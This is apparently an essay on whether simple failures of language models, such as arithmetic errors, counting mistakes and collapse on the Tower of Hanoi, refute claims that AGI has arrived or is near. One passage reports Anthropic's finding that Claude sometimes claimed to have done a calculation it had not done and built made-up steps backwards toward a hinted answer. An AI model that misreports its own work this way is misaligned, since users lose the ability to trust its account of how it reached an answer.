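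Tokenization explains some other counting errors less well. GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether the number of 1s was odd or even in every string of up to four 0s and 1s, but then called the count in 11000 odd. That string has only two 1s, whether the model receives it as five digits or as 110 and 00. Sato's title overstates this result, which rests on one wrong answer among the 32 strings of that length, from a model that had to reply immediately. His other example shows a more serious failure. GPT-5.2 accepted a string of 11 parentheses as balanced, though an odd number can never balance. GPT-5.2-Thinking, which does write out steps, often made the same mistake when Sato tried that string in January 2026.

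A weakness in counting can also look like a weakness in reasoning. Critics had cited GPT-4's poor results on letter-string puzzles with an altered alphabet as a failure to reason by analogy. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as people on these puzzles once it could run code to count positions in the alphabet. GPT-4 still had to solve the analogies itself, so most of its trouble had been with counting.

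### Inside the network

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows the activity inside Claude as it adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the full paper, describes part of the exact path as a kind of lookup table, in which one feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from 95 rules out 85 and 105.

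When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model's account of its working is therefore poor evidence of how it works, including when a critic asks it to explain its own mistake. But Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also covers only Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's lightweight models.

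Nikankin and colleagues reached a compatible result, mainly with Llama models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each push the answer in roughly the right direction. One neuron they list boosts tokens such as "5", "05" and "005", and they classify it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6. No single rule is reliable, but enough of them together can produce the correct answer.

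Shortcuts like these work much better for the ends of a long product than for the middle. The last digit of 127 × 82 depends only on the 7 and the 2, and the leading digits of the factors are enough to estimate the product's size. The middle digits depend on almost all the digits of both factors. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models particularly struggle with the middle digits.

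In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found similar signs in the wrong answers of small open models. They gave five models 16,991 multiplication problems and allowed no written steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right on products of one- and two-digit numbers and 26.5% on products of two three-digit numbers, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for guesses. The model seems to track parity better than the digit itself. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern, so it isn't a general feature of how networks multiply. The grouping of digits into tokens can't be the main problem here, because Gemma receives every digit separately and still got only 2.6% of the products of two three-digit numbers right.

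### Teaching a network to multiply

Bai and colleagues studied whether a network can learn to do long multiplication without writing out the intermediate steps. They trained small networks from scratch on products of two four-digit numbers. A two-layer network trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% of new products completely right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. Both learned to produce the digits at the ends of the answer but never learned most of the middle ones.

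Bai and colleagues then trained another two-layer network on examples that included the written steps, and removed eight tokens of those steps at each stage until only the question and the answer were left. This network got 100% right. It had learned to compute partial products in its first layer, store them at earlier positions in the text, and use its second layer to fetch the ones it needed for each digit.

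A simpler change worked almost as well. Bai and colleagues went back to plain questions and answers but added a second training goal, which was to predict each column's total from the network's internal activity. The quantity that training tries to reduce became

L = L(text) + λ × average of (predicted total − true total)²

where L(text) is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token and λ sets the weight of the added goal. In the example of 127 × 82, the true totals are 14, 61, 24, 10 and 1. With this hint about what to keep track of, the two-layer network reached 99% without ever seeing a written step.

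The same design therefore failed or succeeded depending on how Bai and colleagues trained it, which refutes the claim that networks of this type can't multiply. Ordinary training didn't find the method. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. On a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable values is enough. But both solutions relied on people who already knew how to multiply and built part of that knowledge into the training or the layout. Neither solution helps with a skill that nobody has broken down in this way, and an AGI would need to pick up many such skills.

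### With and without written steps

In 2023, written steps did not seem to solve the problem either. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included all the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen instead of learning the procedure, and that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, might be inherently limited at such tasks.

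Results from reasoning models have since weakened the second conclusion considerably. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 500 problems of each type, with numbers of up to about 15 significant digits. Where possible, each model was tested at low and high levels of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

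| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | None | 74.6 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Maximal | 92.4 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 | 11,901 |

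The same GPT-5 got one multiplication in seven right when it could write little and nearly all of them right when it could write more, so a critic and a defender could each truthfully quote one of those results. The better result is expensive. At OpenAI's price for text from GPT-6 Astra, 8,749 tokens would cost about 44 cents, for a multiplication that a pocket calculator does for practically nothing. Written steps don't guarantee success, since Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens and still got most of its multiplications wrong.

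Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use tools but couldn't check whether the commercial ones used them anyway, so they treat the results as upper limits on what the models can do unaided. Hidden use of a calculator may have raised GPT-5's score, but it evidently raised Gemini's little or not at all.

Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and it did much better on long numbers than any of the models that couldn't run code. It still gave some wrong answers, because it either hadn't run a program or had miscopied the result.

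None of these studies tested Astra or the other leading models released in the second half of 2026. On the evidence so far, the best models from 2025 could already do long addition and multiplication well when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, GPT-5.2 could reliably multiply only numbers of up to about two digits each.

### Changing the problem

Some older tests changed familiar problems without making them larger. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues used unusual number bases. In base 9, each column is worth nine times the one to its right, so 27 + 34 is 62. A model that repeats ordinary addition will answer 61. Wu and colleagues also asked models to count on from a given number, to check that they understood the notation. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), the models understood the instructions, so confusion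 about the notation doesn't explain the consistent and substantial drop in their scores. An adult who understood base 9 and took enough time would be unlikely to keep slipping back into base 10.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 word problems from a popular school-level benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The researchers suggest contamination as one explanation, meaning that the original questions were in the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, the stronger of two models they single out as performing well on the new versions.

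Mirzadeh and colleagues also take it as a sign of fragile reasoning that some models' scores varied by 12 to 15 percentage points across the 50 sets of questions, but luck alone could explain this. If a model had an 85% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst sets would typically be about 16 points apart. The spread therefore adds little to the fact that these models got some school-level problems wrong. Much stronger evidence is that scores fell by up to 65% when a question included one extra clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as the size of some of the apples in a question about how many there are.

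Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic, so they used numbers that the models could handle. Their study therefore doesn't prove that models can't do sums, although critics sometimes cite it as proof. The strongest model they tested was o1-preview, so the study provides good evidence about the systems of 2024 but little about later ones.

### Marcus and the calculator

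In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus writes that he is not interested in an AGI that can't do arithmetic. He was responding to the objection, raised in a dispute about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, that people make such mistakes too. He argues that people invented calculators because they make mistakes, and that an AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. He adds that people fail mostly because they lack memory, which doesn't excuse failures by a model that has gigabytes of it.

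The point about memory is only partly right. Those gigabytes mostly hold the values that the model learned in training, and they don't give it anywhere to write down a carry. But a model that can write out its steps can record carries there, so a lack of working space hardly excuses Gemini 2.5 Pro's 42.2%.

Defenders reply that it is unfair to compare a model's instant answer with a person's written one, since few adults could reliably multiply 127 by 82 in their heads within a second or two. GPT-5 has done very well when it can write out its working. Marcus co-wrote the ten-domain definition of AGI, under which GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including arithmetic. By that standard, arithmetic is no longer what keeps the best models from being AGI.

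Another reply is that customers use a model together with its tools. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use a tool for larger calculations. Marcus's own criterion partly supports this reply, because a language model with a calculator fairly literally combines adaptability with machine reliability. He anticipates the reply and objects that models aren't reliable even at using code to make up for their weaknesses. The disagreement is then about how often a model uses a tool when it should. Sato points out that a model may skip the tool for a small multiplication or to save space in its context window.

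Suppose a model calls a calculator on a share u of the problems that it needs one for. If it gets a fraction e of such problems wrong unaided and a fraction d wrong with the tool, its overall error rate is

(1 − u) × e + u × d

GPT-5 gets 85.8% of multiplication problems wrong at minimal reasoning. If a model with that error rate used a calculator 99% of the time, and got 0.1% of those problems wrong (an invented figure), about 1% of its answers would be wrong overall. Nearly nine in ten of those errors would come from the few problems it tried unaided. The model would therefore make fewer errors if it were better at mental arithmetic or at recognising what it can't do unaided.

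A wrong answer can also be hard for the user to notice. GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 is within 1% of the correct one and has the right last two digits, so a user wouldn't spot the mistake at a glance. A warning that the model was unsure could have prompted the user to check. Sato's test can't show whether the model would have given one, because he told it to reply with only the integer. The other answer-only tests have the same limitation.

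Anthropic has more direct evidence of misplaced confidence. When its researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the network. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led there. A user can inspect a program that a model has run, along with its output, but made-up steps look just like real ones, and the only way to catch them is to redo the calculation.

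## When does a simple failure refute a claim about AGI?

Critics use simple failures to argue that AGI hasn't arrived, that it isn't near, or that language models don't understand what they are doing. A lost game or a wrong sum doesn't prove any of these by itself. A recurring failure refutes the claim that AGI has arrived if ordinary adults succeed under the same conditions and the definition of AGI requires reliability at that kind of task. It refutes the claim that AGI is near only if developers can't fix the cause in time, which is much harder to show.

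### The argument against arrival

With every premise stated, the argument that AGI has not arrived is:

1. Under definition D, an AGI reliably does everything that an ordinary adult reliably does.
2. Ordinary adults reliably do task T.
3. The system does not reliably do T.
4. Therefore the system is not AGI under D.

The argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. One failed task is enough, because a single exception makes a claim about "everything" false. So failing at a children's game can count against such a claim even if the system can prove theorems.

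But many definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter and the "competent" level in *Levels of AGI*, don't require a system to do everything an adult does. A critic who points to a simple failure without naming a definition has refuted only claims that rely on a strict one. If an executive announces AGI without defining it, though, critics can fairly judge the claim by a strict definition.

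T also has to be the same task for the adult and the system. If the adult can use a pencil for a long multiplication but the model has to answer at once, both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because they are about different tasks.

One bad answer doesn't show that a system can't do T reliably. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item an observation rather than a diagnosis. The model may have answered badly by chance, the question may have been ambiguous, or the marking software may have misread the answer. The paper defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar questions.

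*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this more precise. It assigns each question a probability that the model will answer correctly within a given computing budget, and sets two thresholds. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold and reliable above the upper one. In between, results vary from one attempt to the next, so a critic can post a genuine failure and a defender a genuine success. If the definition of AGI requires reliability, a critic can refute a claim that AGI has arrived by showing only that the model is below the upper threshold, and one successful attempt doesn't rebut that.

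A sensible upper threshold is the rate at which ordinary adults succeed. Suppose adults get T right 99% of the time. A system that was just as good would still have about an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, so one failure shows little. Its chance of failing two or more times would be less than 2%, so two failures are fairly good evidence that it is worse than an adult. This calculation assumes that the critic decided on 20 attempts in advance, rather than trying until the model failed.

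The table applies these premises to some well-known failures and to a less entertaining one, the lack of lasting learning.

| Task | Do ordinary adults do it reliably? | Do leading models fail to do it reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply long numbers at once, without notes | No | Yes |
| Multiply 15-digit numbers with notes | Perhaps not, since there is a lot of room for slips | GPT-5 got 97.8% right |
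| Draw at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent | Probably, but Rada and Lisý tested no adults | Gemini 3.1 Pro drew every game, and GPT-5.4 lost 4 in 100 |
| Finish a chess game without an illegal move, seeing the position each turn | Almost always | Unclear, because ChessBench's summary doesn't record what the models saw |
| Use next month what one learned at work this month | Yes | Yes, by default |

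Only the last row clearly satisfies both premises. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires lasting learning, so the argument succeeds there. The answer in that row could change if Astra's experimental notes turn out to preserve skills as well as facts.

### What a system can do and what it does

Defenders often reply that a model has an ability but didn't show it in the test. Cognitive scientists describe this using a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip in performance but still knows the verb.

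Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same allowance for machines. He compares machines with babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Psychologists tested what babies know with puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. They apparently expected unsupported things to fall but had too little control of their hands to act on that expectation.

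For fairer comparisons, Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a different task that suits it. He and a colleague tried the second option with meaningless patterns that image-recognition networks label "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". Nobody would describe the patterns that way unprompted, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from a fixed list, they picked the networks' labels more often than chance would predict. At least part of the odd behaviour therefore came from the answer format.

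Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes two similar cases for language models. In the first, people did better than models at matching subjects to verbs in long, nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. In the second, models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when the prompt asked which was better English. Answering the question takes an extra skill that has little to do with grammar.

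Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* offers a definition that allows for such cases. Roughly, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds when it "tries" under at least one set of background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the way the software picks each token. The paper gives the example of Kevin, whose ability to tell Ming vases from forgeries is in question. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have guessed, and if he judges a hundred correctly, he may have memorised which ones were fake. If he judges several wrongly in a dark room, he may still be an expert.

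By this definition GPT-5 can multiply long numbers, because it does so reliably when it writes out its steps, even if it does badly without them. But Harding and Sharadin also recognise abilities specific to a deployment, the setting in which people use the model, and these are the abilities an employer needs. If a model does a job well only after a specialist has rewritten the prompt, it has the ability, but a customer who doesn't know the right wording gets little from it. The distinction between competence and performance is therefore a good answer to "the model can't do T" but a poor one to "the product doesn't reliably do T", which anyone who claims that a commercial system is AGI has to deny.

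Critics can also be unfair by scoring a machine against an inflated picture of human ability, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how a linguist might do this by ignoring people's slips when judging their grasp of grammar but expecting near-perfect scores from a network. A critic can avoid this bias by testing some adults on T. Using people as the standard is not itself a bias here, because most definitions of AGI explicitly compare machines with people. Under those definitions, a failure at something people do counts even if the machine is superhuman elsewhere.

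### When an excuse stops working

A model's defender can always blame a failure on the prompt, the tokens or the time limit. If we accept every such excuse, no test can show that a system lacks an ability. Firestone's safeguard is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again.

Chimpanzees, for example, can't pronounce English, and that might have hidden a talent for language. Researchers therefore placed a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack this talent than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

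Firestone describes a similar case in which image-recognition networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The images were plain, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. He concludes that the difference is probably deep, at least for networks of that design.

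The same procedure works on language models. GPT-5.2-Thinking often accepted a string of 11 parentheses as balanced even though it could write out its steps, so the usual excuse for GPT-5.2's errors, that it had to answer at once, can't explain this failure. That excuse was correct for GPT-5's multiplication errors, which mostly disappeared when the model could write more.

Harding and Sharadin's definition leaves a loophole, because no finite number of failed prompts can prove that no better prompt exists. Their procedure also discards any answer that the model wasn't "trying" to get right, which could let a defender discard embarrassing failures. They reduce that risk by having researchers decide in advance how to test for trying, and they warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. It would also help if anyone who offered an excuse for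 a failure had to name a change that would remove it. If the model still fails after that change, the failure should count.

### The argument against imminence

The argument that AGI is not near also starts from a failure, but it has to say something about the future:

1. The system fails T now.
2. An AGI would have to do T.
3. The failure comes from a limit that developers will not overcome within the period of the forecast.
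4. Therefore AGI will not arrive within that period.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim about the limit, because few people on either side deny that today's systems fail at some simple things. Brockman admitted this in the same interview where he forecast AGI within a couple of years.

A failure that persists from one generation of models to the next is a reason to believe in a lasting limit. Marcus says the problem is structural, because these systems often go wrong on things unlike those in their training. According to R&D World, he says he wrote about this in 1998 and has seen it "over and over" since. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, seems to agree, and his view deserves weight because he is hardly a sceptic about neural networks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, quotes him as saying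 last autumn that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing".

But "goes wrong outside its training" is so broad that some mistake will always fit it. To show a lasting limit, critics should follow one task through several generations of models and record how often each model fails. If the failure rate goes from 40% to 20% to 10%, critics can find examples in every generation, but the problem is disappearing. A rate that stayed near 40% while scores on other tasks rose would be much better evidence of a limit.

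A mathematical proof that a system can't do something counts against imminent AGI only if its assumptions describe the systems that developers will be using. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its layers, a limit that more training can't remove. But the same work shows that a transformer can solve more problems if it writes intermediate steps, as reasoning models do.

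Failure after targeted training is probably the most useful evidence in practice. If a system still can't do T after training on plenty of examples, ordinary progress is unlikely to help. The networks that couldn't compare shapes after a million examples are a good case, but they show a limit of one design, which developers can change. For language models, targeted training has mostly worked, as it did for Liu and colleagues with legal chess moves and for Bai and colleagues with multiplication, so it is hard to blame language models' failures at either task on a permanent limit.

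These repairs don't resolve Sutskever's complaint, because in both cases researchers knew which skill was missing and trained the model for it. If an AGI has to pick up thousands of skills that nobody has listed, fixing failures one by one could take a very long time. To judge whether AGI is imminent, we need to know whether a repair for one task also helps with others.

A critic doesn't need to be certain about any of this. AGI can't arrive within a period unless developers make every necessary repair by then, so

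P(AGI within the period) ≤ P(every necessary repair within the period)

Suppose, for illustration, that reaching AGI requires fixing three failures, and each has a 70% chance of being fixed within two years. The chance of fixing all three is about 34% (0.7³) if the fixes are independent, but 70% if a single advance would fix them all. A long list of failures can therefore make AGI seem less likely than it is if the failures share a cause. Illegal chess moves, miscounted letters and dropped carries in addition look like three problems, but they may partly be one problem with keeping track of information from step to step.

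### The argument against understanding

Some critics draw a conclusion about how models work:

1. The system succeeds at many tasks of one kind but fails at T, a close relative.
2. A system that had learned the general rule would not fail at T.
3. Therefore its successes rest on shallow regularities, such as memorised answers and rules of thumb.

A system can give a wrong answer even when it has the right method, so the claim about the general rule is false as it stands. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks that researchers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. One network had already formed a general method for these sums while it was still getting new ones wrong. Answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered with the method, and its scores improved once further training had removed them.

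Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be real ability. In their view, a huge table of memorised sums isn't competence because it is useless for new sums, but an algorithm that works on new sums could be, even if no person would use it.

The argument is much stronger when the critic can name the shortcut. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training photographs of malignant lesions. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspected that it used three crude rules, one of which was to answer yes if the sentences shared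 enough words. They wrote new examples where these rules gave the wrong answer, and BERT did much worse. It failed where it would be expected to fail if it used the rules, a pattern that a single strange mistake can't show.

Harding and Sharadin turn this into a general test. If a model is really doing a task, its answer should change when the question changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when it doesn't. One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190. If Friday's number becomes 45, the answer should become 193. If the remark about size is deleted, it should still be 190. A model that turned every number into an operation would subtract the five and answer 185, so that answer would suggest this particular shortcut.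 An answer of 1,900 would suggest an error but not its cause.

We can sometimes learn more about how a model reaches its answers from its successes than from its failures. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing. The models can't have reached those answers by reasoning about information they didn't have.

Good evidence that a system used one shortcut doesn't show that all its successes are shallow. Bhatia's network solved scrambled 15 puzzles but not nearly finished ones, and he points out that human learners fail the opposite way. Its method worked on a vast range of boards and failed on a small set, so neither "it understands the puzzle" nor "it only memorised" describes this well.

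### Jagged intelligence

Researchers call it jagged intelligence when a system does very hard tasks but fails some easy ones. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, used the term in 2024. O'Toole (2026) recounts in *Phrase* that a 2023 paper co-written by Ethan Mollick had already described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and others, seemingly no harder, that it can't do. Firestone noted the pattern earlier still, in 2020, citing machines that could solve college-level problems but not always 1+1+1+1+1+1+1.

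Karpathy links this uneven ability to training in an essay reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). He says models improve most near tasks that software can check, so the same model can resemble both a brilliant polymath and a confused schoolchild. He adds that human intelligence is also jagged, in its own way. That is a fair point about intelligence in general, but it gives less support to a claim that AGI has arrived, because a definition that requires a system to match people uses the human mix of strengths and weaknesses as its standard.

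Mitchell explains why jaggedness makes AI hard to judge. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, so we can safely assume that someone who passes a calculus exam can add, but we can't safely assume the same of an AI system. Critics are right to raise this point against anyone who infers from exam results that an AI system has common sense.

The same reasoning limits what critics can infer from failures. If success at calculus told us nothing about addition, then

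P(adds | does calculus) = P(adds)

and it follows that

P(does calculus | can't add) = P(does calculus)

as long as neither outcome is certain. Statistical independence runs in both directions. A critic who thinks AI abilities are completely unconnected therefore can't use a lost game of tic-tac-toe to argue that a model is bad at science. In reality the abilities are partly connected, since scores on many of Epoch AI's benchmarks rise together. A simple failure is then some evidence about other tasks, but less than it would be for a person.

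Brockman accepts jaggedness and still forecasts AGI, as long as the system's "floor" covers almost any intellectual task on a computer. In effect, he replaces "everything" in the argument against arrival with "almost everything", so one failed task can't refute his claim, but enough failures in a broad sample could. Suppose "almost any" means 95% of such tasks, and a tester draws 60 at random rather than using tasks that critics picked because models fail them. A system that met the standard would fail seven or more only about 3% of the time, so seven failures would be good evidence against the claim.

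Brockman's position is coherent, but he hasn't said how many exceptions "almost" allows or how to count them. The counting matters because losing at tic-tac-toe and failing to learn from experience are each a single weakness, but the second could put a system below Brockman's floor in most jobs.

### When a single success proves something

Striking successes need the same scrutiny. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that AGI has arrived only if no lesser system could have helped to find it, and nothing supports that assumption. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) notes that AI from Google and OpenAI solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad while its common sense remained in doubt. The same reasoning applies to harder problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says, in a discussion of competence,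 that passing one test doesn't establish a capacity and failing one doesn't disprove it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues made a similar objection before the Riemann proof, when models had solved some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. They cite Terence Tao's view that these results mostly came from quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and add that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open, but their main point, that solving isolated problems doesn't establish generality, still holds.

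What a single result proves depends on the claim, but a success can show more than a failure. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It could in principle produce any text, including a correct proof. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰, so luck can't explain a long proof that a checker accepts. A capable system, however, can fail an easy task for many trivial reasons.

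| Claim | One failure at T | One success at T |
|---|---|---|
| The system always does T | Refutes it | Supports it very little |
| The system can do T under some conditions | Hardly counts against it | Strong support if T is too hard for luck and the answer wasn't copied |
| The system does T as reliably as an adult | Weak evidence against it | Weak evidence for it |
| The system reliably does everything adults do | Refutes it only if the failure recurs and adults do T | Supports it very little |
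| Systems of this kind can never do T | Supports it very little | Refutes it, barring luck and outside help |

A single counterexample can refute an absolute claim, such as a developer's claim that a model never errs or a critic's claim that AI will never do something. But one success or failure doesn't help much in forecasting AGI.

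## On what grounds can a failure test be contested?

When a model fails a test, its defenders can argue that the test was at fault. They argued this about a 2025 Apple paper on logic puzzles and about low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Apple's main measurement held up against most of the objections, but its interpretation did not. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall.

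### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning models on four puzzles that researchers can make harder by adding one piece at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n stacked disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
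| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given pattern | Roughly proportional to n |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model attempted every puzzle 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, versions of the models that don't reason before answering did at least as well as the reasoning versions. Reasoning helped with medium-sized puzzles. Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi.

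Other results made Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the puzzles' difficulty didn't fully explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but usually went wrong by about the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. The paper concludes that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This result led Gary Marcus to ask whether language models had suffered a knockout blow.

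### Long answers and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, appeared the same month. It attributes the collapse to the design of the tests.

One objection is that some answers were too long for the models' token limit. Each extra disk doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need 82,000, more than the 64,000 Apple allowed. No model could have passed at 13 disks, however well it reasoned. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen admits that accuracy collapses well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. The evidence is a transcript in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

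A model that stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after 40 to 50 moves, so the models made mistakes long before they would have needed to save space. The revision also drops towers of more than 12 disks.

The objection to River Crossing was much stronger. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had marked models as failing when they didn't solve those cases. The revised paper leaves them out and says that they need a boat that holds four, which amounts to accepting the objection.

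Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. The models did this with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy reliably. Lawsen takes this as proof that the models' reasoning was intact. But the program is a few lines long and a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. Apple had already given the models the method, and they still couldn't carry it out. Both results make sense if the models knew how to solve the puzzle but couldn't write out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

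### Which objections survived

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. To avoid long answers, they asked for a few moves at a time and supplied the current position with each request. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. The pair began to struggle at four disks, mostly making legal moves but going round in circles. These results are good evidence that the output limit did not cause the collapse.

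The replication's River Crossing results helped the defenders. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings, and nobody breaks the rule because every actor always travels with the right agent. The hardest puzzle was much smaller, with five pairs and a boat for three.

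Shojaee and colleagues defend their River Crossing result by pointing out that most of the models they tested already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle. That puzzle used a two-seat boat, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boats. The result therefore applies to the models Shojaee and colleagues tested, not to reasoning models in general.

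Another, simpler explanation for the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is that small random errors add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers labelled ten disks in random order, so that a language model couldn't recite a memorised solution, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a mathematical model of accumulating errors. Its simplest version is the pⁿ formula for a run of legal chess moves, applied to disk moves.

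| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

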